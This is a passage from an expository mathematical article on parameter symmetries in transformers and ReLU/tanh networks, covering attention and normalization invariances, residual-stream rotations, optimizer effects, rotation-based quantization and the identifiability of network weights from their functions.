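The head's function therefore depends on its four matrices only through the two products W_QᵀW_K and W_OW_V. Each product has the same form as a two-layer linear network with hidden width d_h. If both products have rank d_h, any two factorizations of the same product differ by an invertible matrix, so A and B cover every change to the four matrices that preserves both products.

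A block adds up the outputs of its heads, so reordering the heads also leaves its function unchanged, as long as each head's four matrices move together. Most implementations store the heads' output matrices side by side in one wide matrix, so reordering the heads also means reordering the matching blocks of columns.

Bias vectors add two more symmetries, which are shifts rather than matrix multiplications. Adding a vector t to every key adds the same amount, qᵢᵀt/√d_h, to token i's score with every token j. Softmax's output does not change when a constant is added to all its inputs, so a key bias has no effect in a head of this kind. Adding t to the value bias adds W_Ot to the output, because the attention weights sum to 1, and subtracting W_Ot from the block's output bias cancels this.

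Interpretability research often compares internal vectors by the angle between them. Yao, Li and Liu (2026) point out in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* that the cosine between two queries can change under A, so it depends on the choice of weights and not only on the function the model computes. No fixed inner product avoids this problem, because the allowed changes include multiplying all queries by a number c, which multiplies any inner product of two queries by c². Only an inner product that is always zero would stay the same.

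### Rotary positions and shared keys

The scores above don't depend on the order of the tokens. Many current language models encode the order with rotary position embeddings, or RoPE, which group the coordinates of queries and keys into pairs and rotate each pair by an angle proportional to the token's position. Each pair has its own frequency. If Θₘ is the combined rotation at position m, the score between a query at position m and a key at position n is proportional to

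(Θₘq)ᵀ(Θₙk) = qᵀΘₙ₋ₘk,

which depends only on the distance between the tokens.

The matrix A must satisfy AᵀΘₜA⁻ᵀ = Θₜ for every distance t, so it must commute with all the rotations. If the frequencies differ, A cannot mix one pair of coordinates with another. Within a pair, the only invertible matrices that commute with a rotation by a general angle are rotations multiplied by a positive scale. So in each pair, A rotates the query by an angle φ and multiplies its length by s, while A⁻ᵀ rotates the key by the same φ and divides its length by s. With two free numbers for each of the d_h/2 pairs, A has d_h in total, compared with d_h² in plain attention (64 instead of 4,096 for a 64-dimensional head). If two pairs shared a frequency, A could mix them, and together they would have eight free numbers instead of four.

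Angles between queries are still not meaningful under RoPE, because each pair of dimensions that RoPE rotates together can have its own scale, as Yao and colleagues also point out. The value-output matrix B can still be any invertible matrix, because RoPE does not act on the values. Adding the same vector to every key is no longer a symmetry, because RoPE rotates that vector by a different angle at each position.

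Sharing weights between heads also reduces the number of independent invertible maps. In grouped-query attention, several query heads use the same keys and values. If the shared W_K changes by A⁻ᵀ, every query matrix in the group must change by the same A. If the shared W_V changes by B, every output matrix in the group must change by the same B⁻¹. With 32 query heads and 8 key-value heads, a block has 8 independent choices of A and 8 of B instead of 32 of each. Query heads can still be permuted within a group, and so can whole groups within a block.

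### Gated MLP neurons

An ordinary transformer MLP with GELU activations has only the reordering symmetry, because GELU does not allow rescaling. Many newer models use a gated MLP called SwiGLU, in which each hidden neuron multiplies two signals. A neuron with gate weights g, input weights u and output weights w adds

w · s(gᵀx) · (uᵀx)

to the stream, where s(z) = z/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) is the Swish function, a close relative of GELU. The factor uᵀx has no activation function, so replacing u by cu and w by w/c changes nothing. The number c can be any nonzero number, including a negative one.

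The gate weights cannot be rescaled in this way. Near zero, s(z) is approximately z/2 + z²/4. If s(cz) = m·s(z) for all z, comparing the first terms gives m = c and comparing the second gives m = c², so c = 1. Each SwiGLU neuron therefore has exactly one free scale. A gated neuron with ReLU in place of Swish has a second free scale, which must be positive, because ReLU(cz) = c·ReLU(z) for c > 0.

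### One map for the whole stream

All these changes happen inside a block and leave the residual stream unchanged, but changing the stream's coordinates involves every block at once. The matrices whose output goes into the stream, called writers, are the embedding matrix and the output matrices of every head and MLP. The matrices whose input comes from the stream, called readers, are the query, key and value matrices, the input matrices of the MLPs and the unembedding.

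Suppose first that the network has no normalization. Choose any invertible d×d matrix M, multiply every writer by M on the left, including the bias vectors that go into the stream, and multiply every reader by M⁻¹ on the right. The embedding now produces Mx instead of x. The first block's readers remove M, so all its internal numbers are the same as before, and its writers put M back. The sum is

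Mx + Mf(x) = M(x + f(x)),

which is the old stream multiplied by M. The same argument applies to each later block, and the unembedding removes M at the end.

François and Ravera (2026), in *Toward Manifest Relationality in Transformers via Symmetry Reduction*, list biases and the MLP's pointwise activations among the things that break a general change of basis. This is correct when the surrounding weights stay fixed, but if they change along with the stream, M⁻¹ and M cancel before the activation function, so its inputs stay the same.

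In the feedforward networks of the previous section, each hidden layer had its own matrix. Residual connections force all blocks to share one. Suppose the stream x is transformed by M before a block and by N after it. The residual connection carries Mx, while the new stream should be N(x + f(x)), so the block would have to add Nf(x) + (N − M)x. The matrices that write the block's output to the stream can supply Nf(x), but the block doesn't compute the extra linear term (N − M)x. So N must equal M, and the same argument applies to every block.

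*ARO* (2026), a paper on optimizers for large models, describes networks without residual connections, where each layer can have its own rotation as long as the weights that write one layer's output match the weights that read it in the next. *Transformer models are gauge invariant* (2024) keeps the residual connections and inserts rotations into them so that each layer can have its own. This changes the architecture, so it is not a symmetry of the original network's parameters. Residual connections restrict reorderings in the same way, so *GradMetaNet* (Gelberg, Eitan and colleagues, 2025), a network that processes other networks' gradients, ties all the neuron spaces along the stream to a single symmetry group.

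### What normalization leaves

Most transformers normalize the stream before each block reads it, and the readers can undo M only if it passes through the normalization. RMSNorm divides a vector by its root-mean-square entry:

RMSNorm(x) = √d · x/‖x‖.

As in the definition of the intertwiner group, we need a matrix M′ with RMSNorm(Mx) = M′·RMSNorm(x) for every x. M′x must then point in the same direction as Mx, so M⁻¹M′ sends every vector to a multiple of itself. Only multiples of the identity do this, so M′ = λM for some number λ. Comparing lengths gives ‖Mx‖ = ‖x‖/λ, so M stretches every vector by the same factor. Therefore M = cR, where c is a positive number and R is orthogonal, meaning a rotation or reflection. Normalization removes c, so the writers change from W to cRW and the readers from W to WRᵀ. Most implementations add a tiny constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero,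 which keeps the symmetry exact for R but makes it very slightly inexact for c.

LayerNorm subtracts the average of the vector's entries and then applies RMSNorm. Adding t**1** to x, where **1** is the vector whose entries are all 1, therefore doesn't change LayerNorm's output. After the change of coordinates, x and x + t**1** become Mx and Mx + tM**1**. These must also have equal outputs for every t, so M**1** must be a multiple of **1**. On the remaining d − 1 dimensions, the vectors whose entries sum to zero, LayerNorm is the same as RMSNorm, so M must act there as a rotation or reflection times a scale, plus any multiple of **1**, which the next LayerNorm removes.

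A single M does not capture all of this last freedom, because each writer can add any multiple of **1** to the stream independently of the others. Replacing a writer's matrix W with W + **1**aᵀ, for any vector a, leaves the network's output unchanged as long as a LayerNorm precedes every reader.

*Transformer models are gauge invariant* derives the same rotations geometrically. The normalized vectors lie on a sphere inside the (d − 1)-dimensional space, and the symmetries are the rotations of the whole space that keep **1** fixed. The paper establishes these rotations as part of the symmetry group but does not claim they are all of it. The scale and the free writes along **1** are additional symmetries.

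*ARO*, by contrast, gives two alternative conditions for a full rotational symmetry: RMSNorm, or LayerNorm with "unit weights", meaning without learned scale factors. The second isn't sufficient if LayerNorm still subtracts the mean. For example, when d = 4, a rotation can send (1, 1, 1, 1) to (2, 0, 0, 0). Two stream vectors that differ by (1, 1, 1, 1) have the same LayerNorm output, but after the rotation they differ by (2, 0, 0, 0) and generally have different outputs, and no layer that reads from the stream can undo this.

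The claim becomes correct after one preparatory step, which is possible because writes along **1** don't affect the function. The step subtracts the mean from each column of every matrix that writes to the stream. The stream's entries then always sum to zero, so RMSNorm can replace LayerNorm without changing the function. Every rotation of the stream is a symmetry of the new network.

*ARO* also tested the invariance numerically on a randomly initialized transformer with about a million parameters. It measured the largest change in the predicted next-token distribution using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of the difference between two distributions. A shared rotation caused essentially no change with RMSNorm and a very small one with LayerNorm. A different random rotation for each matrix caused a much larger change. The small LayerNorm error is expected in a random network, where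 only about 1/d of the stream's squared length lies along **1**. A trained network, which the test did not cover, could have a larger share there.

Normalization also makes some angles meaningful. Without it, a direction v added to the stream becomes Mv, while the weights w of a linear probe (a simple classifier that reads the stream) become M⁻ᵀw. Yao and colleagues stress that v and w are different kinds of object, although both are lists of d numbers. If M is orthogonal, the two rules coincide, and cosines between stream vectors don't change. In LayerNorm models, the component along **1** is arbitrary, so cosines are comparable between equivalent networks only after subtracting each vector's mean from its entries.

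### Gains and tied embeddings

Normalization layers usually end with a learned factor for each coordinate, called a gain, and LayerNorm often adds a learned bias β as well. If G is the diagonal matrix of gains, a reader W receives G·N(x) + β, where N is the normalization without learned parts. Rotating the stream changes N(x) to RN(x), and the gains stand between R and the reader. A suitable change of the reader removes the problem:

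W becomes WGRᵀG⁻¹, and β becomes GRG⁻¹β.

Multiplying out shows that the reader still computes WGN(x) + Wβ whenever every gain is nonzero. So gains do not reduce the symmetry as long as each reader can change freely.

Many models, including GPT-2, tie their embeddings by reusing the embedding matrix E as the unembedding Eᵀ, so the two cannot be changed separately. Without normalization, E becomes ME and the tied unembedding becomes EᵀMᵀ, but canceling M requires EᵀM⁻¹. If E has rank d, EᵀMᵀ and EᵀM⁻¹ are equal only when Mᵀ = M⁻¹, so M must be orthogonal.

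A final RMSNorm with gains makes the condition stricter. Under a rotation R, the tied unembedding becomes EᵀRᵀ, and the output stays the same only if the gain matrix G becomes RGRᵀ. This matrix must be diagonal, so if all the gains differ, R can only reorder coordinates and flip signs. An overall scale c is still allowed, because the final gains can be divided by c. The table lists the maps M that remain in each case, assuming that the embedding matrix has rank d and all final gains differ.

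| Final normalization | Separate unembedding | Tied embeddings |
|---|---|---|
| None | Any invertible matrix | Orthogonal matrices |
| RMSNorm without gains | Orthogonal matrices times a positive scale | Orthogonal matrices |
| RMSNorm with gains | Orthogonal matrices times a positive scale | Reorderings and sign flips, times a positive scale |
| LayerNorm with gains | Orthogonal matrices that keep the direction of **1**, times a positive scale, plus anything along **1** | Reorderings and one common sign flip, times a positive scale |

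In a tied model with LayerNorm, the head and MLP output matrices can still write any amount along **1** without changing the function, but the embedding generally cannot, because the same matrix is also the unembedding. Giving the unembedding its own copy of the matrix restores the rotations but uses more memory.

### How the published classifications compare

The symmetries given by the matrices A and B and the reordering of heads match those that Zhao and colleagues list for multi-head attention in their survey. Two papers prove that an attention block has no other symmetries under stated conditions. *Equivariant Neural Functional Networks for Transformers* (2024) first shows that different heads cannot replace one another, and then that the two products of each head determine the block's function. Two of its theorem's four assumptions allow the step from the products back to the factors,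 as the rank condition did above.

Wang and Wang (2026), in *Complete Characterization of Gauge Symmetries in Transformer Architectures*, prove the same for weights in general position and extend the result to RoPE. Their query-key group for RoPE consists of one nonzero complex number per coordinate pair, which rotates and scales that pair's plane. They also tested the transformations on pretrained GPT-2 models with 124 million to 1.5 billion parameters. Valid transformations preserved the outputs to machine precision, and invalid ones caused large errors.

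*Functional Equivalence in Attention* (2026) treats position-dependent scores more generally. It gives each head a separate score matrix for each pair of positions and requires pairs at equal distance to share the same matrix, a condition RoPE satisfies. Two blocks compute the same function exactly when their difference is zero everywhere, so the paper first works out when a multi-head attention map is identically zero.

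Other papers report smaller groups, mostly because they consider only rotations. François and Ravera allow only orthogonal matrices between queries and keys because they say a general A would need a compensating change in the inner product. Replacing W_K by A⁻ᵀW_K compensates for A without changing the inner product. *GaugeQuant* (2026) and *Dead-Direction Conditioners* (2026) give one angle per coordinate pair for RoPE and leave out the scales.

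Wang and Wang describe the complete model's symmetry group as the product of the groups of its separate layers, which is the claim hardest to reconcile with the derivations. The product is right if the residual stream's coordinates stay fixed, but it doesn't include all the parameter changes that preserve the network's output. It omits the reordering of MLP neurons and the shared rotation of the stream, which every RMSNorm model with a separate unembedding has. It also omits the shift of the key bias, which is a symmetry of GPT-2.

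### Do the stream's coordinates mean anything?

*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage et al., 2021) argues from this shared rotation that the residual stream has no privileged basis, meaning that nothing in the architecture makes its coordinate axes special. Rotating the stream and all the matrices that interact with it would not change the model's behavior. An MLP's hidden neurons do have a privileged basis, because the activation function acts on each neuron separately. The derivations above support the claim about the residual stream for RMSNorm with a separate unembedding. However, LayerNorm singles out one direction, and tied embeddings with unequal gains single out the axes themselves.

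The axes of a trained model look different from other directions, which they would not if training treated all directions alike. Tim Dettmers and colleagues reported in *LLM.int8()* (2022) that a few coordinates in large language models hold values far larger than the rest. Elhage, Robert Lasenby and Chris Olah studied the effect in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* (2023) by measuring kurtosis, a statistic that is 3 for a normal distribution and larger when extreme values are common. In a stream without special coordinates, the entries of a typical activation vector should look roughly normal, but in their trained models the kurtosis was well above 3.

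They considered three possible causes of the special coordinates: LayerNorm, rounding errors, and the Adam optimizer. They ruled out the first two with some confidence and provisionally blamed Adam. In one experiment they placed fixed random rotations between the stream and the matrices that read and write it, so that the stream's axes no longer matched the axes in which Adam updates the weights. The model trained about as well, but its stream no longer had special coordinates. Rounding happens along the stream's own axes, so if it were the cause, the special coordinates should have remained.

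Because Adam scales each entry of the gradient separately, its first step moves every weight with a nonzero gradient by η, in the direction opposite to the gradient's sign. If two weights have the gradient (3, 4), Adam's first step is −η(1, 1). If we rotate the coordinates so that the same gradient becomes (5, 0), Adam's step is −η(1, 0), which is −η(0.6, 0.8) in the old coordinates. The two runs start from equivalent networks, but the networks are no longer equivalent after one step.

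A function symmetry is also a symmetry of training if transforming the weights before training gives the same result as transforming them afterward. Under plain gradient descent, orthogonal maps meet this condition because the gradient rotates along with the weights. A general invertible M does not, because it multiplies a writer's weights by M but its gradient by M⁻ᵀ. Rescaling a ReLU neuron changed its learning speed in the previous section for the same reason. Under Adam, only reorderings and sign flips meet the condition. The distribution of the starting weights also matters, since a rotation preserves the distribution of independent normal entries but not of uniform ones. Per-coordinate gains don't meet the condition under rotation even with gradient descent, because each gain is tied to one axis.

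*Symmetry Breaking in Transformers for Efficient and Interpretable Training* (2026) examines rotations within attention heads, which preserve both the function and the idealized dynamics of gradient descent with momentum. Like the rescaling of ReLU neurons, these rotations give conserved quantities, which resemble angular momentum in physics. In a head with d_h dimensions, the query-key and value-output rotations each give d_h(d_h − 1)/2 conserved quantities, or 2,016 if d_h is 64. This count assumes plain attention, since with RoPE the query-key rotations would have only one angle per coordinate pair.

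Some optimizers account for these symmetries. *Dead-Direction Conditioners* removes the part of each update that moves along a symmetry direction. On a small task where test accuracy rises long after the network has fitted its training data, a transformer with RoPE reached a final accuracy of 0.977 when the method used only the rotations that RoPE permits, and 0.955 with general rotations. Restricting the method to RoPE's rotations also halved the variance between random seeds. The advantage is small and comes from one toy task, but it agrees with what the derivation for RoPE suggests.

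The optimizer Muon is rotation-equivariant, as *ARO* notes, so rotating the gradient rotates the update in the same way. If Adam makes the stream's coordinates special, a model whose writers and readers are all trained with Muon should not have special coordinates, apart from effects of the gains and the initialization. *ARO*'s method applies a chosen rotation to each gradient, runs an ordinary update rule in the rotated coordinates and rotates the result back. In the paper's largest runs, AdamW, a common version of Adam, needed roughly 1.35 times as many steps as this method to reach a given loss. The speedup is weak evidence for the role of symmetry, because by default the method uses a separate rotation for each matrix, which is not a symmetry of the network. In preliminary tests, sharing rotations between the writers of one layer and the readers of the next did better than either separate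 rotations or one rotation for the whole network, although only the single rotation is an exact symmetry.

### Rotating trained models to compress them

Quantization stores a model's weights or activations with fewer bits, for example 4 instead of 16. With 4 bits, each number is rounded to one of 16 levels. The levels must cover the largest value, so a single outlier widens the gaps between them and increases the rounding errors of all the other numbers. Rotating the residual stream can spread an outlier over all the coordinates. For example, a Hadamard matrix scaled to be orthogonal has entries of ±1/√d, so with d = 4,096 it turns one value of 100 into a contribution of about ±1.6 to each coordinate. In exact arithmetic the rotated model computes the same function as the original, but its activations are much easier to round accurately.

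Saleh Ashkboos and colleagues used this idea in *QuaRot* (2024) to quantize weights, activations and the stored keys and values to 4 bits. They reported that a 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model kept 98.2% of its original accuracy. The gain from rotating is further evidence that trained models have special coordinates, because a random rotation would not make the activations easier to round if the axes were no different from other directions.

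*GaugeQuant* learns the rotations instead of fixing them in advance, within the limits derived above. Between values and output, it uses one full rotation for each key-value head, which all the query heads in the group share. It does not use the query-key rotations that RoPE permits, because they have too few angles to suppress outliers. Inside the MLP, it could rotate the hidden values H before the output matrix W multiplies them, since HW = (HR)(RᵀW) in its row notation. Rᵀ can be merged into W, but the activation function prevents merging R into the weights before it, so the model must multiply by R each time it runs.

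*SliceGPT* (2024) uses rotations to make the matrices smaller. It rotates the residual stream so that the coordinates are ordered by how much the activations vary along them, then deletes those with the least variation. The rotation preserves the network's function exactly, so only the deletion introduces error. The method removed up to 25% of the parameters of a 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model while keeping 99% of its zero-shot performance. The residual connections would normally require the same rotation in every layer, but the best rotation differs from layer to layer, so the compressed network has an extra matrix in each connection to convert between rotations.

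## Whether the known symmetries are the only ones

The derivations so far prove that certain transformations preserve a network's function, so every fiber contains at least a whole orbit. They do not prove that the fiber contains nothing else. For ReLU networks, if two parameter settings of one architecture compute the same function on every input, can reordering and positively rescaling the hidden neurons always turn one setting into the other?

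Some parameter settings have symmetries beyond the known ones. For example, if a hidden neuron's outgoing weights are all zero, its incoming weights can take any values without affecting the output. In tanh networks, such settings have volume zero, so a randomly drawn network almost surely has no extra symmetries. The same holds for ReLU networks with one hidden layer, but with two or more hidden layers, these settings take up a positive share of parameter space.

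### Tanh networks

In 1992, Héctor Sussmann settled the question for networks with one hidden layer of tanh neurons and one output. His theorem has three conditions: every outgoing weight is nonzero, every neuron has at least one nonzero incoming weight, and no two neurons have identical or exactly opposite incoming weights and biases. If any condition fails, a network with fewer neurons can compute the same function. If all three hold, the only other networks of the same size that compute the function are those obtained by reorderings and sign flips.

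A network with a single input shows why. Let f(x) = v₁tanh(w₁x + b₁) + … + v_h tanh(w_h x + b_h) + c, and let x take complex values. Tanh becomes infinite at iπ/2 plus any integer multiple of iπ, so neuron j becomes infinite along a column of points with real part −bⱼ/wⱼ and spacing π/|wⱼ|. The column's position and spacing give the incoming weight and bias up to a common sign, and the strength of the singularities, vⱼ/wⱼ, then gives the outgoing weight. For example, 3tanh(2x − 1) has its column at 0.5, with spacing π/2 and strength 1.5. The only other neuron with the same column and strength is its sign-flipped copy, −3tanh(−2x + 1). If two neurons share a column position, the singularity nearest the real axis belongs to the one with the larger |w|, so we can identify that neuron first, subtract it and repeat the process on the rest.

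Charles Fefferman used singularities of this kind in 1994 for deeper tanh networks. Near a singularity of one layer, the input to the next layer grows without bound, so the next layer has infinitely many singularities crowded around that point. This crowding shows which neurons come first. His theorem assumes that all weights and biases are nonzero, no two biases in a layer have the same absolute value, and the ratio of two weights leaving the same neuron is never a fraction with a small denominator. Random weights satisfy these conditions almost surely, and the function then determines both the architecture and the weights. According to *Complete Identification of Deep ReLU Networks through Łukasiewicz Logic* (2026), later work showed that the identity tanh(t) = −tanh(−t) is the only source of redundancy in tanh networks of any architecture.

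### Reading a ReLU network's weights from its folds

A ReLU network's function is made of flat pieces, and its slope changes only where some neuron switches on or off. The set of inputs where a neuron switches is its fold, which the literature calls a bent hyperplane. In 2020 David Rolnick and Konrad Kording showed how to recover a network's weights from its folds. Their idea is easiest to follow on a small network with two hidden layers:

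f(x₁, x₂) = [[x₁]₊ + 2[x₂]₊ − 2]₊.

1. **Find the folds.** Evaluate f along many lines and record where its slope jumps. The second-layer neuron's fold has three pieces. It runs along x₂ = 1 for negative x₁, then straight from (0, 1) to (2, 0), then along x₁ = 2 for negative x₂. The first-layer folds x₁ = 0 and x₂ = 0 show up only where the second-layer neuron is active, above (0, 1) and to the right of (2, 0).
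2. **Sort the folds into layers.** A first-layer fold is straight. A later neuron's fold bends where it crosses an earlier one, because the later neuron's slope changes there. Two crossing folds normally form four pieces, and the two that line up belong to the earlier neuron. At (0, 1) only three pieces are visible. Two of them border the region where f is constant, and these belong to the later neuron.
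3. **Read the first layer.** The lines x₁ = 0 and x₂ = 0 give the weight vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1) and zero biases, up to a factor for each neuron.
4. **Read the second layer from the bends.** Below the line x₂ = 0, the bent fold is perpendicular to (1, 0). Above it, the fold is perpendicular to (1, 2). Crossing the line can only change the second-layer neuron's slope by a multiple of (0, 1), so that multiple is 2. The neuron therefore weighs [x₂]₊ twice as heavily as [x₁]₊. Since its fold passes through (2, 0), its bias is −2.
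5. **Decide which side of each first-layer fold is active.** If the first layer contained [−x₂]₊ instead of [x₂]₊, the bent fold would be perpendicular to (1, 0) above the line, which it isn't.

Researchers have since used the same geometry to copy models they can only query. The method requires that the folds of every pair of neurons in adjacent layers cross and stay visible in the network's output. Grigsby, Lindsey and Rolnick (2023), in *Hidden Symmetries of ReLU Networks*, take the theorem to mean that a network meeting these conditions has no symmetries beyond reordering and rescaling. They call any further redundancy a hidden symmetry.

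Grillo and Montúfar (2026) state the theorem more narrowly in *Most ReLU Networks Admit Identifiable Parameters*. Their version compares only networks that both meet the conditions, so a network that violates them could still compute the same function as one that meets them. It also leaves a sign undetermined for each neuron in the last hidden layer. Step 5 doesn't work there because the output layer only adds its inputs, so there is no later fold whose bend would show which side of a neuron's fold is active.

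### Flips that cancel

The undetermined sign is a real ambiguity, and it already appears with one hidden layer:

[x]₊ + [y]₊ + [−x − y]₊ = [−x]₊ + [−y]₊ + [x + y]₊.

This follows from the fact that [t]₊ = t + [−t]₊ for every number t. Applying this to each term on the left gives the right side plus x + y + (−x − y), and these added terms cancel. At (1, 2), for instance, the left side is 1 + 2 + 0 and the right side is 0 + 0 + 3.

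Both networks have the same three distinct folds, x = 0, y = 0 and x + y = 0, and neither has dead or duplicate neurons. Yet reordering and rescaling cannot turn one network into the other, because a positive factor keeps the direction of a weight vector and every direction on the right is the reverse of one on the left. Both networks compute half of |x| + |y| + |x + y|, and this formula does not show which side of a fold is active.

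The general rule follows from the same calculation. Flipping a set J of hidden neurons means reversing the signs of their incoming weights and biases, and it subtracts

Σ vⱼ(wⱼ·x + bⱼ), summed over the neurons in J,

from the output. The output bias can absorb the constant part, so a flip can go unnoticed exactly when the products vⱼwⱼ add up to zero. (With several outputs, each product is a matrix.) This is an equation between weights, so the networks that satisfy it have volume zero. Replacing [x]₊ by [1.01x]₊ in the example already breaks it, and the flipped network then differs from the original by 0.01x. Near such a network, two settings that are far apart in parameter space still compute almost the same function.

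Another exception is a pair of neurons that together compute a linear function. For every number t,

[x + t]₊ − [−x − t]₊ − t = x,

so the fold of such a pair can slide anywhere.

Henning Petzka, Martin Trimmel and Cristian Sminchisescu (2020) classified all symmetries of ReLU networks with one hidden layer, as did Ramakrishnan's *A Complete Symmetry Classification of Shallow ReLU Networks* (2026). *The Symmetries of Three-Layer ReLU Networks* (Gegenfurtner, Grillo and Montúfar, 2026) summarizes their finding that almost all of these networks have only the reordering and rescaling symmetries, and that in the exceptions some of the neurons combine into a linear function. The three-neuron identity fits this description, since the linear parts of its neurons add up to zero. It also shows that distinct folds don't guarantee uniqueness, so a correct theorem must also rule out these cancellations.

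This corrects two remarks by Grigsby and colleagues about networks with one hidden layer. They state that no such network has hidden symmetries, but the identity shows that some do. They also imply that the set of networks with hidden symmetries has positive volume, but by the classification it has volume zero.

The identity also shows that a ReLU network can be minimal, meaning that no smaller network of the same depth can compute its function, without being identifiable. The three-neuron network is minimal because a function with three folds needs at least three hidden neurons. For one hidden layer of tanh neurons, by contrast, a minimal network is always unique up to reordering and sign flips.

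### Four ways a deep network hides its weights

With two or more hidden layers, hidden symmetries no longer require exact equations between weights. They can follow from inequalities that still hold after small changes to the weights. Grigsby and colleagues describe four mechanisms and say their list is incomplete. Each mechanism has a simple example with one input.

A ReLU neuron can output zero on every input. The inputs to a second-layer neuron are outputs of ReLU neurons, so they are never negative. If the neuron's incoming weights and bias are all negative, as in [−a₁ − 2a₂ − 1]₊, it is always inactive. Small changes to its incoming weights and bias, and any change to its outgoing weights, then leave the network's function unchanged.

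Two neurons in adjacent layers may never be active at the same time, so the weight between them can vary without changing the network's function. An example is the second-layer neuron [[−x]₊ + w[x]₊ − 1]₊ with w negative. When x is positive, the neuron outputs zero. When x is negative, [x]₊ is zero, so w doesn't matter. Changing w from −1 to −2 therefore has no effect.

A later layer can also flatten a region where an earlier layer had a fold. For example, the network [[x]₊ − 1]₊ equals [x − 1]₊, because the second neuron outputs zero around the first-layer fold at x = 0. The fold can move if the second bias moves with it, since [[x + t]₊ − 1 − t]₊ is the same function for every t ≥ −1.

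The last mechanism arises when the values that reach a neuron cover only part of its input space. Let a₁ = [x]₊ and a₂ = [x + 1]₊. Wherever x is positive, a₂ = a₁ + 1, so the pair (a₁, a₂) stays on a line. If a neuron is active only there, weight can move between a₁ and a₂ without changing its output, as long as the bias is adjusted to match. For example, [a₁ + a₂ − 3]₊, [2a₁ − 2]₊ and [2a₂ − 4]₊ all compute [2x − 2]₊. As the weight moves, the neuron's boundary in the (a₁, a₂) plane rotates around the point where it meets the line.

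### How often random networks have hidden symmetries

Checking a large network directly for hidden symmetries is impractical, so Grigsby and colleagues estimated its functional dimension, which is the number of independent ways that small changes to the parameters can change the function. They computed the gradient of the output with respect to all parameters at many random inputs, stacked these gradients as the rows of a matrix, and used the matrix's rank as the estimate. Each hidden neuron can be rescaled without changing the function, so the functional dimension is at most the number of parameters minus the number of hidden neurons.

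The networks had one output, and all hidden layers were as wide as the input. The weights came from the standard initialization for ReLU networks, and the biases were close to zero. For each architecture, the researchers drew 5,000 random networks, and for each network they used 100 times as many inputs as the maximum functional dimension. They count the output as a layer, so depth 4 means three hidden layers. The table gives the share of networks that reached the maximum.

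| Depth | Width 5 | Width 10 | Width 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 (three hidden layers) | 25% | 48% | 66% |
| 6 (five hidden layers) | 1% | 3% | 5% |

Hidden symmetries become much more common with depth, and rarer with width if the input dimension grows along with the hidden layers. In a second experiment with the input fixed at 5 dimensions, they became slightly more common with width. Grigsby and colleagues suggest that deeper networks vary more in how active their neurons are, which makes dead neurons and flattened regions more likely. Two folds are also more likely to intersect in higher dimensions.

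A finite set of inputs can miss a region where some weight matters, so the measured rank is a lower bound and the true share at the maximum could be higher. The percentages may also overstate how many networks have no hidden symmetries, because reaching the maximum rules out only continuous ones. For example, the three-neuron network from the identity has 13 parameters, counting an output bias, and its functional dimension is 10, the highest possible value. It still has a flipped copy that computes the same function and that reordering and rescaling cannot produce.

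The measured dimensions cluster at values roughly one layer width apart. Grigsby and colleagues argue that dead neurons can't explain this spacing, because a dead neuron should lower the dimension by twice the width, once for its incoming weights and once for its outgoing weights. That count holds for middle layers, but these networks have a single output, so a dead neuron in the last hidden layer has only one outgoing weight and lowers the dimension by the width plus one. Dead neurons in the last hidden layer could therefore produce the spacing, although the experiment does not identify the cause.

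All of these networks were untrained, so the result describes only the distribution from which training starts. Training could kill or revive neurons, or move folds until they cross. Grigsby and colleagues conjecture that a lower functional dimension makes the loss flatter. Since stochastic gradient descent seems to favor flat minima, training might then increase the redundancy. They leave the test to future work, so the table does not show how many hidden symmetries a trained network has.

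### An identifiable region in almost every architecture

The experiment does not guarantee that a particular architecture has any identifiable parameters. Mary Phuong and Christoph Lampert proved in 2020 that such parameters exist when the layers never widen from input to output, although they compared each network only with others in general position. Grigsby and colleagues proved that identifiable parameters exist when every hidden layer is at least as wide as the input. Architectures that first widen and then narrow below the input, such as 4 inputs followed by layers of 6 and 3 neurons, could fall outside both results.

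Grillo and Montúfar closed most of this gap. They proved that if the input and every hidden layer have width at least two, the parameter space contains an open set of identifiable parameters. A set is open if any small enough change to the weights at any of its points stays inside the set. The parameters in this set are identifiable when compared with every other parameter setting, including special ones. All these architectures therefore have the maximum functional dimension given above.

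The proof has four main steps:

1. For generic parameters (all except a set of volume zero, defined by polynomial equations), the function itself reveals whether the folds cross and stay visible as the reconstruction requires. Another generic network with the same function must then meet the conditions too, so the reconstruction applies to both.
2. Generic weights also exclude the cancellations that make sign flips invisible, which removes the remaining ambiguity in the last hidden layer.
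3. For each architecture, Grillo and Montúfar build one network that meets the conditions. In every layer the folds are nearly parallel and cut a chosen region into slabs, and the folds of the next layer run across all of them. At least one neuron per layer is active everywhere in the region, so no later layer can erase a fold. Small changes to the weights preserve all of this, which gives an open set.
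4. Non-generic networks could still compute some of the same functions. They form a lower-dimensional set, so removing the affected parameters leaves an open set.

The width requirement is consistent with this explanation. With one input, folds are single points and cannot cross. After a layer with one neuron, the next layer's folds are all parallel to that neuron's fold, so none of them bend.

If neuron B's fold bends where it crosses neuron A's fold, then B must be in a later layer than A in any generic network that computes the function. A long chain of such bends therefore requires many layers. Grillo and Montúfar use this to show that most architectures have an open set of parameters whose functions no shallower generic network can compute, however wide it is.

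### Minimal networks with freedom left over

Grillo and Montúfar prove that deep networks can have hidden symmetries even without wasted neurons, so removing such neurons does not always restore uniqueness. They construct an open set of minimal parameters whose fibers contain continuous freedom beyond rescaling. This set has positive volume, whereas the three-neuron identity gives minimal but unidentifiable parameters only on a set of volume zero.

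A network with two inputs and two hidden layers of two neurons shows how this can happen:

f(x₁, x₂) = [[x₁]₊ − [x₂]₊ − 1]₊ + [[x₁]₊ − 3[x₂]₊ − 2]₊.

The fold at x₁ = 0 does not appear in f, because both second-layer neurons output zero when x₁ is below 1. So for any t ≥ −1, we can replace [x₁]₊ with [x₁ + t]₊ and lower both second-layer biases by t without changing f.

However, a network with one fewer neuron in either layer cannot compute f. With a single first-layer neuron, the output would depend on only one combination of x₁ and x₂, and f depends on more than one. With a single second-layer neuron, the output would be constant on one side of that neuron's fold, and all other folds would lie on the two lines where the first-layer neurons fold. But inside the region where f varies, it also folds along parts of x₁ = 2, x₁ − 3x₂ = 2 and x₂ = 0, and no two lines contain all three parts. Both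 arguments still hold after small changes to the weights.

### Networks with two hidden layers

Researchers now know the whole fiber for one family of deep networks. Gegenfurtner and colleagues study networks with two hidden layers, which they call three-layer networks because they count the output. They assume a bottleneck, meaning that the first hidden layer has at least two neurons and is no wider than the input. The second hidden layer then receives every vector with nonnegative entries as input.

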